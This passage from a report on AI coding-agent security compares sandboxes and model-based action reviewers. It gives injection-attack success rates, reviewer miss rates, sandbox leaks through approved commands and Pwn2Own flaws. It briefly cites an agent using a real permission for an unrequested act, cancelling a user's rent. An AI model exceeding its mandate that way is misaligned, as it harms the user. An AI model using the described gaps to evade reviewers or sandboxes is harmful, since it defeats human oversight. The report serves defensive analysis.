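Sandboxes can greatly reduce how many decisions a reviewer has to make. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* reports that turning one on cut approval requests by 84% in the company's internal use. Trębacz and colleagues illustrate OpenAI's internal use with 10,000 Codex actions. Of these, 9,280 stay inside the sandbox and need no review. The reviewing model approves 713 of the other 720 and refuses seven. Codex then finds a safer way to continue in four of those cases and asks a person in three.

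The reviewing models still make mistakes. In synthetic tests, OpenAI's model refused 99.3% of actions caused by certain injections and 90.3% of actions that went beyond what the user wanted. Trębacz and colleagues write that it "should not be treated as a guarantee of security". Apollo Research, an AI safety company, tested auto mode with synthetic attacks, and it still missed 7% of them after improvements.

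Another test, commissioned by Anthropic, ran 72 injection scenarios ten times each. Attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 19.03% of the time when Codex had full access and 5.83% with automatic review. Only one of the two settings has a sandbox, so automatic review may not be the only cause of the drop. No attack succeeded against the three Claude models in auto mode, but only 0.09% succeeded without it, so we can learn almost nothing from the test about what auto mode adds for them.

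The usual objections to a model judge still apply, but in these products the judge mostly replaces a person who approves nearly everything. That is reasonable as long as the sandbox and fixed rules still restrict the actions that would do the most harm.

### Separate research on connected problems

These products depend on several defences working together, but researchers have mostly studied the defences separately. Rashidi sorted the 39 papers, from 2023 to 2026, into 17 categories, eight of which contain a single paper. Five papers deal with isolation and six with access control, but none compares an isolation system with an access-control system on the same test. A developer can't learn from these papers whether a sandbox and permission rules together stop more attacks than either does alone.

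None of those eleven papers tests its defence against the bypasses that defeated most of the real lists of forbidden commands. The papers on time-of-check flaws and those on malicious tool descriptions don't cite each other, although in both cases something can change after it passes a check. None of the access-control papers addresses agents that use a genuine permission for something nobody requested, like the assistant that cancels the rent.

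Rashidi's search was not exhaustive, and a missing citation is only indirect evidence that researchers have overlooked a connection. Rashidi also found no study of mistakes in the policies themselves, but *Structured Decomposition for Reliable LLM-Generated Access Control Policies* measured such mistakes. In *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy*, Jha, Anand and colleagues (2026) drew a similar conclusion from 142 studies, finding that most defences address isolated threats and depend on a model's judgement.

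### Unfinished boundaries or impractical ones

These boundaries may have failed because they were unfinished, since many were simple to repair once somebody had found the gap. Anthropic took 11 days to fix the leak that used an approved command. It also reports that the parts it had built itself failed, while the standard isolation software in its products held in every case it describes. Other companies have used and attacked that software for years. Developers can respond by using established components and keeping their own additions small, as Anderson recommended in 1972.

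Alternatively, complete boundaries may be too hard to build and maintain around general-purpose agents. Anthropic has skilled security staff and a strong reason to prevent leaks, yet after fixing one leak through an approved route, it faced another. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls sandboxing "safe but high-maintenance" because developers have to configure it for each new capability.

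Developers also move boundaries for practical reasons. Cowork's agent first ran entirely inside a virtual machine, but any problem starting the machine made the product unusable. Anthropic moved the agent's main loop outside and left only code execution inside. It also moved locally installed add-ons out of the virtual machine, partly because some of them needed to work with other programs on the user's computer. Anthropic considers the reduction in security from moving the loop minimal, but people who had checked the original design would have to check the new one.

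*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* argues that permissions are harder to define for a general-purpose agent than for a phone app. An app does a fixed set of jobs, so its developer can list the permissions it needs before anyone installs it. An agent gets a new job with every request and may discover further steps along the way. It can also often perform the same action through a shell command, another program's interface or a mouse click, so a rule has to cover all of them.

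At the Pwn2Own hacking contest in Berlin in May 2026, contestants demonstrated flaws in Claude Code, Codex and Cursor. The rules excluded unsafe modes and attacks that only fooled the model, so each entry had to cross a security boundary. But ordinary software has flaws too, and the contest paid for 47 new ones in all. The number of published flaws also depends on how hard people look, and nobody has published how many attacks these boundaries stopped.

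Both readings can be true, because a gap that takes a day to close can take months to find. New gaps probably appear more often in agents that can do more things. The bookkeeper's firm can list every way its assistant could move money, close all but one of them and check that one carefully. A coding agent that installs packages and runs unfamiliar programs gains new ways to act almost every week, so some will probably go unguarded. Its users can limit the damage by keeping passwords, production data and their only backups off any machine the agent can reach.
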